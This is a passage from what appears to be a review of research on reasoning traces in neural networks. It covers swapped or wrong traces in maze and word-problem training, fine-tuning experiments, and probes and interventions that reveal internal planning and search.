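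Most of the remaining invalid traces contained something the checker could not parse. In one example, the model used a capital U when it had defined only a lowercase u. This did not affect the answer because every quantity in the problem was zero.

Errors in inputs are harder for a reader to notice. Just over half of the 750 invalid traces look correct unless the reader compares them with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may not be reliable on harder ones, which matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its traces. They do not claim to have measured faithfulness or how well a safety monitor would work.

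The size of the effect may depend on how well the model learned. At 23 operations, their model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported for the same recipe. Training for twice as long did not close the gap. A model that matched the 76.8% result could have invalid traces for at most 23.2% of its correct answers, even if it answered every problem correctly. Answer accuracy at 23 operations varied by about ten points between runs, but the share of correct answers with valid traces stayed between 68% and 71%.

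### Do short solutions show planning?

The training traces contain no unnecessary steps, so a model might write short solutions only because it learned that style. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on padded traces, which compute every quantity in the problem in a random workable order. At 15 operations, the model almost always padded its solution when it could. Although 40.2% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, 37.8% of the problems stated nothing unnecessary. When one in ten training traces had no unnecessary steps, the share of the model's traces without them rose to 73.9%.

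Padding did not clearly lower accuracy. The model trained only on padded traces scored 86.5% on problems with 15 operations, which was lower than the correct-trace model, and 68.7% on problems with 23 operations, which was higher. Padded traces are longer, so training on them may have prepared the model for longer solutions.

This experiment shows that models copy the style of their training traces. It is weaker evidence about whether they can plan, because a model that can plan would also learn to pad its traces if its training rewarded padding. And to copy the minimal style on a new problem, a model still has to work out which quantities are unnecessary.

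However, a model could do that more simply by following the chain of dependencies to its end, without using the question. This would work because the question in every training problem asks for a quantity that nothing else depends on. In the manatee problem, the chain ends at the organs per salt marsh, which is the quantity in the question.

Asking a different question about the same facts can distinguish between the two possibilities. If the question is how many salivary glands a manatee has, only the first three quantities in the table are necessary, and a model that follows the chain to its end would compute two more. Ye and colleagues had already run such a test. On problems with 20 operations, their model's correct solutions contained an average of 0.12 unnecessary quantities, compared with almost none for the original questions.

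Puduppully and colleagues repeated the test and added problems with many more irrelevant sentences. The table gives their results for problems that had 20 operations before the question changed.

| Problems | Question | Right answers | Right answers with an unnecessary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| standard | changed | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| more irrelevant sentences | original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
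| more irrelevant sentences | changed | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Across all the problems with changed questions, 89% to 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model computed were on the chain to the original question, although only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available were on that chain. The model had therefore learned, at least in part, to work toward the end of the chain. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality in iGSM comes from how the questions are posed, and that the standard test cannot distinguish it from planning.

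They are right about the standard test, but their results are better evidence for planning than that test was. A model that ignored the question would compute unnecessary steps in nearly every solution to a changed question. The last column could leave out such failures, because it covers only right answers and a model that answered the original question would usually be wrong. But multiplying the two results shows that the model answered about 84% of the changed questions correctly and with no unnecessary steps on standard problems, and about 69% on problems with more irrelevant sentences.

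So the question usually determines which steps the model writes. Classifiers trained by Ye and colleagues suggest that the exceptions come from errors in planning. When the question was changed in problems with 15 operations, the model's correct solutions included 332 unnecessary quantities. The classifiers had marked 227 of these as necessary before the model wrote anything.

### Why swapping helped in mazes and not here

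The theory of extra tokens offers one explanation, since it implies that irrelevant traces should help only with work a network can do in parallel. A network can find a route through a maze largely in parallel, but solving an iGSM problem means evaluating a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies modulo 23, for which researchers know of no general shortcut. Puduppully and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference on unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar mazes have new layouts but the same grid size, whereas harder word problems require more steps in sequence.

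The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The 12-layer solution-only model does well on problems with up to about seven operations and then declines steadily, and swapped traces don't extend that range. Ye and colleagues also found that depth matters a great deal even with correct traces. On a harder version of iGSM, a narrow 20-layer network solved 87.4% of problems with 32 operations, while a wide 4-layer network with about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%.

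But the decline could also occur because many steps are hard to learn at once from bare answers. Long problems are also rare in the training mixture, where only about one in 225 problems has 15 operations. And while the manatee problem is a single chain, others have branches that a network could compute in parallel, so they require fewer sequential steps than operations.

The solution-only models also had more room to improve in mazes than in word problems. The maze model solved 10.0% of new Wilson mazes, so almost anything that helped it learn could produce a large gain. The word-problem model already answered 87.6% of the training mixture correctly. This explains why swapped traces could not add much to the average, but not why they failed at 15 operations, where the solution-only model was right only 24.7% of the time.

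The reason the solution-only models did poorly may matter more than how poorly they did. Nolte and colleagues' results suggest that the main obstacle in mazes was learning, which swapped traces could make easier by teaching a network about mazes in general. If the obstacle in long word problems is the number of sequential steps, teaching a network about word problems in general would not remove it.

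The training set-ups differ in ways that point in the same direction. Puduppully and colleagues trained on more than 50 million sequences of new problems, many of them easy. Valmeekam and colleagues reused a fixed set of mazes, so their solution-only models were more likely to memorise and had fewer easy cases to learn from. The form of the answer also matters, because an iGSM answer is a single number, while a maze plan has many tokens, so a maze model with a useless trace can keep computing as it writes the plan. The maze networks were also about three times as large.

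An experiment in iGSM could test whether sequential depth or learning explains the difference. Researchers would keep every problem at 15 operations but vary the longest chain of dependent steps from about five to 15. They would train solution-only, swapped and correct-trace models on each kind of problem, once with an unlimited supply of new problems and once with 500,000 reused problems, as in the maze study. If sequential depth explains the difference, swapped traces should help on problems with short chains and fail on those with long ones, however much training data there is. If learning explains it, swapped traces should help most when training problems are scarce, even on long chains that a solution-only model can solve with enough data.

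## Wrong traces in the fine-tuning of pretrained language models

The maze and word-problem models started from random weights, so everything they learned about a line such as "close 0 1" came from their training traces. Deployed reasoning models start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, then adapts it to a task. Before fine-tuning, the model has already learned what tends to follow words like "therefore" or "closing a node". Its training text may have included mazes, and it can sometimes do a task as soon as it learns the answer format.

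Experiments on pretrained models are closer to deployed systems but harder to interpret. If accuracy stays high after training on wrong traces, the model may have ignored the traces and used skills it already had. If accuracy falls, the wrong traces may have damaged those skills. The most useful comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on answers alone, because that model also learns the format of the task.

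### Qwen3-8B on mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment with the pretrained model Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The mazes and traces were in ordinary text, with a sentence for each cell that A∗ adds to the open list or closes. The table shows plan accuracy.

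| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first search | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| solution-only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results preliminary but largely consistent with those of the models trained from scratch. They stress that training on swapped traces made the model far more accurate than it was before fine-tuning. But training on plans alone raised accuracy just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing to the gain. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen may have already trained on mazes and needed only to learn the answer format.

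Swapped traces greatly helped models trained from scratch. With a pretrained model, they led to slightly worse results than no trace on the three kinds of maze without loops, and results 23 points worse on drunkard's-walk mazes. This fits the idea that swapped traces help a new network learn general facts about mazes, which a pretrained model may not need. It also counts against the idea that extra positions are useful in themselves. On depth-first mazes, the solution-only model's score could have risen by 22 points, but adding thousands of irrelevant tokens did not raise it.

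Correct traces did help the pretrained model. The correct-trace and swapped models were trained on the same mazes, plans and traces, differing only in which trace went with which maze, yet the correct-trace model led by 23 points on depth-first mazes. On the three loop-free kinds of maze, every correct plan it produced also came after a valid trace. The models trained from scratch often failed to complete a correct trace, which may be why correct traces gave them no advantage over swapped ones. Evidently, a model that can reliably follow the algorithm benefits from training on traces that match their mazes.

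This benefit did not extend to drunkard's-walk mazes, where the solution-only model did best. The correct-trace model solved 53.4% of them, and only a third of those plans followed a valid trace. Like the model trained from scratch, it had learned a procedure that works on loop-free mazes but often fails on others. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 8-point gap between the solution-only and correct-trace models is less certain than the larger gaps.

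The paper's example of a correct trace has the values of *g* and *h* the wrong way round. The search starts at (16,16) and ends at (8,8), and the first line gives the starting cell a cost so far of *g* = 16 and an estimate to the goal of *h* = 0, although the search has not moved and the goal is 16 moves away. The other lines have the same error. This may be only a slip in preparing the illustration, since the example's maze description also has a different start and goal from the trace. If the training data contain the same swap, it would mislead a reader at every line but would not hurt the model, because a network can learn to use any consistent label, whatever its ordinary meaning.

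### Question answering with checkable traces

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested wrong traces on questions about a given text. One of their three datasets, CoTemp QA, consists of questions about events that overlap in time. In one example, the text lists a man's employers, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, which employed him from 1964 to 1975.

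A program wrote a two-part trace for each question. The first part classifies the question, here as one about something that happened "during" something else. The second quotes the relevant fact, here the sentence about the museum. For the incorrect traces, the program chose a wrong category and a wrong fact, such as a job in Lisbon in the 1950s, but kept the right answer. Because the traces have a fixed form, a program can also check both parts of the trained models' traces.

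The other datasets are MARCO, which contains questions that people typed into Bing, and bAbI, a set of simple reading tests. The table gives answer accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model | Solution-only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
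| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces gave better results than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse results in the other four. Their advantage was clearest for the two small models on CoTemp QA. It disappeared with the larger Llama model, although Bhambri and colleagues describe that result as consistent with the others.

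Correct traces also did no better than bare answers in most cases, probably because these questions need little intermediate work. The model only has to find the right fact and copy the answer from it, and it may be able to find the fact without writing a trace. If so, a trace mainly gives it a chance to commit to the wrong fact.

The models trained on incorrect traces often wrote traces that were partly correct. On CoTemp QA, they named the right fact 57% to 75% of the time, although their training traces were supposed to name wrong ones. On MARCO, they named the right passage more often than the correct-trace models did. Either the scoring is lenient or the models did not learn the errors, and either way their right answers may have depended on right facts in their traces. bAbI was the only dataset on which they never named the right facts. On that dataset, the Llama model scored 8 points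 lower when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones, while the Qwen model scored no lower.

Bhambri and colleagues' best-known figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This appears to be the share of all test problems on which both the trace and the answer were correct. That share will be low whenever correct traces are rare, however useful they are, so it doesn't show that a correct trace usually precedes a wrong answer.

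On bAbI, for example, the trace and the answer were both correct on 22.6% of problems, and only the answer was correct on another 71.5%. The models named the right facts on only 24.7% of problems, so at least 91% of correct traces were followed by a correct answer, compared with at least 92% of incorrect traces. Whether the trace was correct made almost no difference to the answer on this dataset, which supports the paper's main claim better than the 28% does.

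Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test and concluded that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. The test found no relationship, but that does not show that none exists. They ran it only on models trained with incorrect traces, and that training did nothing to link the two kinds of accuracy.

### Traces that people find easy to follow

Even a correct trace may be hard to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA: short, correct traces written by a program; long traces from DeepSeek's R1; summaries of the R1 traces; and explanations based on them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the summaries and explanations. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each kind and asked 100 people to rate the traces, with 25 people rating each kind.

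R1's traces were the best training data for three of the four models, while the program's traces were among the worst for training. But people found R1's traces the hardest to follow. On a five-point scale, participants rated them 3.31 for helping to explain why the model reached its conclusion, versus 4.86 for the program's traces. They also rated R1's traces as much more mentally demanding, at 4.65 versus 2.31.

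Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the text that improves a model's answers from the text that explains them to users. The ratings support this, but the training results do not show that traces are useful because they are hard to read. The program's traces consist of a category and one or two facts, whereas R1's are long and work through the question. A fairer test would vary the traces' readability while keeping their length and content the same.

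The ratings also don't measure faithfulness. Participants gave the explanations 4.29 for showing why the model reached its conclusion, almost a point more than they gave R1's own traces. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations afterwards, without access to R1's internal computation.

### Wrong values, wrong order and wrong problem

Experiments on long reasoning text suggest that different kinds of errors in a trace have different effects. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 mathematics solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Each solution begins with a long section of "thoughts", full of checks and changes of approach, and ends with a tidy worked answer. The researchers altered the training text in different ways and tested the resulting models on four sets of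 mathematics problems.

| Training text | Average accuracy on the four sets | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| none (model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| unaltered | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| all digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| all sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
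| all steps in the thoughts shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| all steps in the thoughts deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| all steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Small differences in the table deserve caution because AIME 2024, a math competition, has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. The average score of the model trained on wrong answers fell by 3.2 points, mostly because it solved three fewer AIME problems.

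**Wrong values.** The result for random digits is less surprising than it looks. Suppose a program replaces a share *q* of the digits, each with a random digit from 0 to 9. If the network can work out what a digit should be, its best prediction gives that digit a probability of

(1 − *q*) + *q*/10,

and gives each of the other nine digits a probability of *q*/10. With *q* = 0.7, the right digit has a probability of 0.37 and each wrong one has 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most likely, so a model that usually writes its most likely token will calculate correctly despite its training data. With *q* = 1, all ten digits are equally likely and the training text teaches the model to write random numbers. This would explain why accuracy barely falls up to 70% and then collapses.

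So this experiment shows that a pretrained model can learn from noisy text, but not that the numbers in a trace are unimportant when the model uses it. The solutions with wrong final answers are also weak evidence, because a long solution may contain one fatal mistake among dozens of correct steps, and most of what the model learns from it is sound. Changing digits in the trained model's own trace and letting the model continue would test more directly whether it uses those digits.

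**Wrong order.** Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning, although every step was still about the right problem. Unlike random digits, shuffling changes what the model learns to write. Li and colleagues found that more than 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model also referred to earlier calculations it had never made.

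This is evidence that relations between steps matter, because a step can use an earlier result only if that result is already there. It fits the theory that written tokens help with serial work by carrying results forward. But shuffled text is also unlike anything the model saw in its earlier training, which may explain part of the loss. Shuffling only a third of the steps left average accuracy at 62.3%, about the same as replacing 70% of the digits.

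**Wrong problem.** Replacing all the steps with steps from other problems did more harm than shuffling or deleting them. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than before fine-tuning, and 5 points lower than after training with no thoughts. Irrelevant steps were therefore worse than none in mathematics, as they were in the arithmetic word problems. The worked answer after the thoughts was still correct, so the model could have learned to ignore the thoughts. It apparently did so in part, since it still solved 77.0% of MATH500, the easiest of the four sets.

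The replacement steps came from many different problems, so the result was not a coherent solution to any of them. This makes the test harsher than the maze experiment, in which each swapped trace was a complete run of A∗ on another maze. Li and colleagues' experiment therefore combines irrelevant content with broken connections between steps. Giving each problem the complete thoughts from another one would test the effect of irrelevant content alone. The Qwen3-8B results suggest that complete but irrelevant traces may do little harm on tasks the model can already do without a trace, but more harm on unfamiliar ones.

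### Wrong solutions as preparation for reinforcement learning

Traces with wrong answers can also prepare a model for later training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning helps some models more than others. They used Countdown, the number game from the earlier *Stream of Search* study, which Gandhi led. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%.

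Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama seldom did. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example solutions containing such behaviour, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. This step, which they call priming, let Llama match or exceed Qwen. Solutions that all ended in wrong answers worked as well for priming as correct ones.

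A wrong solution in this game can contain a lot of correct work. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, a response might include the attempt (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23, a note that this is too low, and then a different attempt. Even if the response never reaches the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, its arithmetic and its reason for rejecting the first attempt are correct. The model can learn from this how to propose an option, test it and move on. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that reach the target, so the examples don't have to include successes. The result shows that priming doesn't require right answers, but it doesn't show that the steps can be meaningless.

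The control conditions support this reading. Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with empty reasoning sections and with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real examples. After reinforcement learning, these models scored only about 30% to 35%, no better than Llama without priming. Empty priming also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours. Extra length was therefore not enough, but the control does not rule out that useful computation could occur at the placeholder positions, because when a model always writes the same placeholders, reinforcement learning has no variation in them to select from.

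In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues further trained Llama on mathematical web text instead of Countdown examples. Llama later reached Qwen's level when the text had been selected for checking, backtracking and similar behaviour, but not when the text contained little of this behaviour. This makes it less likely that priming worked only by teaching the model Countdown.

Qwen's written reasoning changed during training. Early on, it included comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, Qwen tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked. It still had to detect which combination worked, so it presumably checked each one without writing the check down. If so, counting phrases that express verification would underestimate how much checking the model does. The same count could overestimate checking in a model that writes these phrases without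 checking anything.

### Local coherence after reinforcement learning

In mathematics, no program can check a free-form trace the way the maze validator checks a run of A∗. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the steps, but they disagree about what it should look for. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) defines validity as whether a step follows logically, and coherence as whether the preceding text is sufficient for that step. A step that skips an intermediate result can therefore be valid but incoherent. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) define coherence as the absence of identifiable errors in the steps. They treat it as weaker than validity, so every valid trace is also coherent.

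Samineni and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the grade-school questions of GSM8K using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for errors in the traces. For example, a trace that gives one third of 9 as 4 contains a calculation error, and one that adds two overlapping groups of students without subtracting the overlap breaks a rule. The training rewarded only the final answer, but the traces appeared to become more coherent. On problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its traces had no errors, compared with 0% of the original model's.

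That comparison is much weaker than it looks, because Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was correct. The original model answered all of these problems wrong, so its score had to be 0% whatever its traces contained. For the same reason, the results cannot support the paper's claim that reinforcement learning improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. On problems that both models solved, which give a fairer comparison, the trained model scored up to 96% and did consistently better than the original.

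GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge, choosing the right label for only 57.8% of the traces that people had already labelled. Half of those traces appear to have had no errors, in which case always answering "no error" would have scored about 50%.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same model and questions to test whether rewarding the steps makes traces more valid. They rewarded one version of the model only for its final answer, another only for the share of its steps that matched the reference solution, and others for a weighted mixture of the two. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and judged trace validity on 45 of them.

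| Reward | Answer accuracy | Traces judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding the final answer raised accuracy while the share of valid traces fell, as it did in some of the maze models. The fall from 56% to 40% could be due to chance, since with only 45 questions it amounts to seven traces. The low share when only steps were rewarded is less likely to be due to chance, and it contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that this reward led to more valid steps. Palandye and colleagues report that the model trained with this reward wrote long traces that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Rewarding matches to individual calculations apparently does not ensure that the calculations form a consistent argument. However, the model with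 the smallest share of valid traces gave the most correct answers.

Reinforcement learning may also improve a model's answers without making it better at recognising bad steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, 13 times during training on arithmetic. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but its internal representation of an arithmetic error inserted into a trace did not change.

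## Evidence from inside the models

On mazes like those in its training data, a model trained on swapped traces writes out a search of an imaginary maze, then usually gives a correct plan for the real one. The plan must come from a computation that the trace does not record. If the trace is invalid, the model did not run A∗ exactly as written, but it might still have searched in its layers. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the vectors it computes in each layer.

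### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict one fact from an activation. A linear probe computes *w*·*x* + *b* for an activation *x* and predicts yes if the result is above a threshold. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on runs for which they know the right answer, then test the probe on new runs. In the nine-cell maze, for example, they could train a probe on the activation at the last token of the problem to predict whether one can move from (0,1) to (1,1).

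A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it. The problem statement lists every wall, so it would be surprising if the activations contained no information about them. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the fact. For example, a probe that predicts a move five steps ahead may only be detecting the direction of the goal. A powerful enough probe could also extract a list of walls from the activation and solve the maze itself, which is why researchers prefer linear probes.

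To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the output. If the probe detects a wall between (0,1) and (1,1) after the change, a model that was about to go through (1,1) should go through (0,0) instead. In a common version called activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a run on one problem into a run on another. Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because the change may have been too small, in the wrong place, or so large that it broke the network.

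### Maps of the maze

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers to write a path through a maze without first writing a search trace. The input lists pairs of connected cells in random order, followed by the start and the goal. In their best model, which has about 9.6 million parameters, linear probes could reconstruct the maze from the single vector at the marker that opens the path. This representation of the maze was present by the second layer. During training, the models got better at solving new mazes at about the same time as their representations of the maze became easier to decode.

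The model's paths did not always follow its map. On new 6×6 mazes without loops, 99.2% of its paths reached the goal, but only 84.0% stayed within the corridors. The study included no interventions, so it could not show how much the model relied on the map.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two models with six layers and about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. To find the map, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one thing. In one model, a single number recorded whether two particular cells were connected. The other model used two numbers, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues suggest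 that earlier attempts to edit such models with probes failed because a probe's direction would have disturbed both numbers at once.

Switching on the number for a connection that did not exist could make the model take a route through the wall. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the model with the two-part code, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. However, the removal test was unfair to that model because it used inputs with one more connection than those in its training data, and the model failed on these even without an intervention.

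These models therefore use an internal map. However, any method of finding a route requires information about where the walls are, including simple rules that never evaluate an alternative. To show that a network searches, researchers have to find out how it uses the map.

### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, worked out most of how one small transformer finds a path through a tree. Each tree has 16 points, with at most two branches from each point. The model receives the links in random order, along with the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and has to write the path from root to goal. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of new trees.

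In the example used earlier to explain the Clever Hans cheat, the links are 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, the start is 7 and the goal is 2. In the first layer, the model combines the two ends of each link, so the vector at the 2 also records that 2 comes after 5. At the position where the model has to write the next step, the second layer looks up what comes before 2 and finds 5. The third layer looks up what comes before 5 and finds 7, the start, so the next step is 5. Each layer after the first goes back one link, so six layers can trace five links.

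Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the account is right, the output of the attention operation in layer ℓ depends only on which point lies ℓ − 1 links above the goal. Researchers should then be able to replace that output with one from a completely different tree, provided that the same point lies in that place. They measured the result as

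(loss after replacement − loss of random guessing) / (loss of intact model − loss of random guessing),

where the loss is the average prediction penalty. A value of 1 means that the replacement did no harm. For paths of up to five links, the result was close to 1.

For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other points in the tree and joins the resulting pieces. It stores these pieces at tokens that carry no useful information, such as commas, or whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens with ones from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones. When the joined pieces do not reach far enough, the model guesses, favouring branches that do not end immediately.

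The use of commas shows that a transformer can learn to use the positions of meaningless tokens as working memory without the special training the small 3SUM network needed.

It is less clear that the method is a search. Each point in a tree has only one point above it, so there are no alternatives to choose between when climbing from the goal. By the working definition of genuine search, this part is a chain of lookups. The model comes closer to search when it works from several points at once, because it builds pieces of path that it may not need.

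Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models by next-token prediction, but their models failed to learn this kind of backward chain. The shape of the problems probably explains the difference. In their graphs, only the first move involves a choice, and making it correctly requires tracing the whole chain back from the goal. A tree can have choices all along the path, and those near the goal need only one or two lookups. A network can learn these first and then extend the method to choices farther from the goal.

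A model that writes intermediate steps can also trace the path backward from the goal in its text. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses models that first write the path from the goal up to the root, the step that an A∗ trace leaves out, and then rewrite it in forward order.

### Merging sets of reachable points

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied graphs with one-way links and no loops, where going backwards from the goal can also involve choices. The model sees the links, a start and a goal, and has to give only the next point on a path from the start to the goal. They found that the trained network stores, for each point, a set of points reachable from it, and that each layer enlarges these sets by merging them.

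Suppose two arms lead out from point 1: 1→2→3→4→5 and 1→6→7→8→9. The goal is 5, so the model has to choose between 2 and 6.

| Point | Set after reading the links | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |

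In the first merge, point 2's set has 3 at its far edge, so it gains everything in 3's set. In the second, it has 4 at its far edge, so it gains everything in 4's set, which includes the goal, 5. Point 6's set never includes 5, so the answer is 2. All the points merge sets at the same time, and each merge can double the length of the paths that the sets cover, as in the doubling calculation for a 900-cell maze.

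To check whether a network works this way, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and noted which changes lowered the score of its answer. Then they altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on. From this they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 problems. The merging method accounted for almost all the problems in the well-trained models, but they did not find it when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network.

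This is the clearest evidence that a transformer can search without writing intermediate tokens. The network follows both the wrong arm and the right one, keeps the results separate, and takes its answer from them, so it meets the working definition of search. It does not search in the order A∗ would, and no A∗ trace could describe what it does.

Whether a network learns the method depends heavily on its training problems. A model trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when the goal was far away, because distant goals are rare in such graphs. A six-layer model trained on near and distant goals in equal numbers was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. A model trained on goals up to 12 steps away also solved problems with goals 13 and 14 steps away, but none further. It had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so it could solve its training problems without learning to double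 the sets at every layer.

Training on problems that are too hard can also do damage. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* reports that a one-layer model learned a correct method when no two connected points in its training graphs were more than three steps apart, the most that one layer can handle in that study. When the limit rose to four steps, the model began to rely on a rule of thumb for the graphs it could not handle. When the limit was two, it also struggled to learn the correct method.

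Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks at each graph size, each with different initial weights, and gave each network 236 million examples. Even with ideal training problems, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with more parameters did not reliably need less training. They conclude that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search under standard training, although they allow that much larger models might behave differently.

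They also had the model write out a depth-first search, continuing it one node at a time. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tested, so writing the steps made the task easier to learn. But the task still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models used more computation to learn it.

These graphs have a few dozen points, while Nolte and colleagues' model planned routes through mazes of 900 cells without writing out a search trace. Mazes are probably easier partly because a cell in a grid always has the same possible neighbours, which a network can learn once. In a random graph, the network has to work out each point's neighbours from the input every time. The limit Saparov and colleagues found may therefore be weak evidence about mazes.

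A model can also combine internal and written search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough to write a depth-first search efficiently, and that each further layer can double how far the model looks ahead before each move. A model that looked ahead this way would avoid writing out many dead ends, so its trace would be shorter than a plain depth-first search. Every line of the trace could be valid, but it would show only part of the search.

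### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The best evidence of internal planning in Sokoban comes from recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. These networks are not transformers and write no trace. They learned to play by reinforcement learning, taking a picture of the puzzle as input and choosing one move at a time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined one with 1.29 million parameters. It has three layers and runs them three times for each move. The puzzles have four boxes on a 10×10 grid. The researchers trained linear probes to predict what the network would do later, then used the same probes to intervene. If *p* is the probe's direction, *h* the activation and α the reading they want, the new activation is

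*h*′ = *h* + max(0, α − *h*·*p*) *p* / ‖*p*‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading, *h*·*p*, to α. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, where 100 is perfect. The other columns show how often the intervention had the intended effect on the network's behavior.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intervention worked, on average | Intervention worked, best case |
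|---|---|---|---|
| direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction in which the player will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| which target will receive the next box | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

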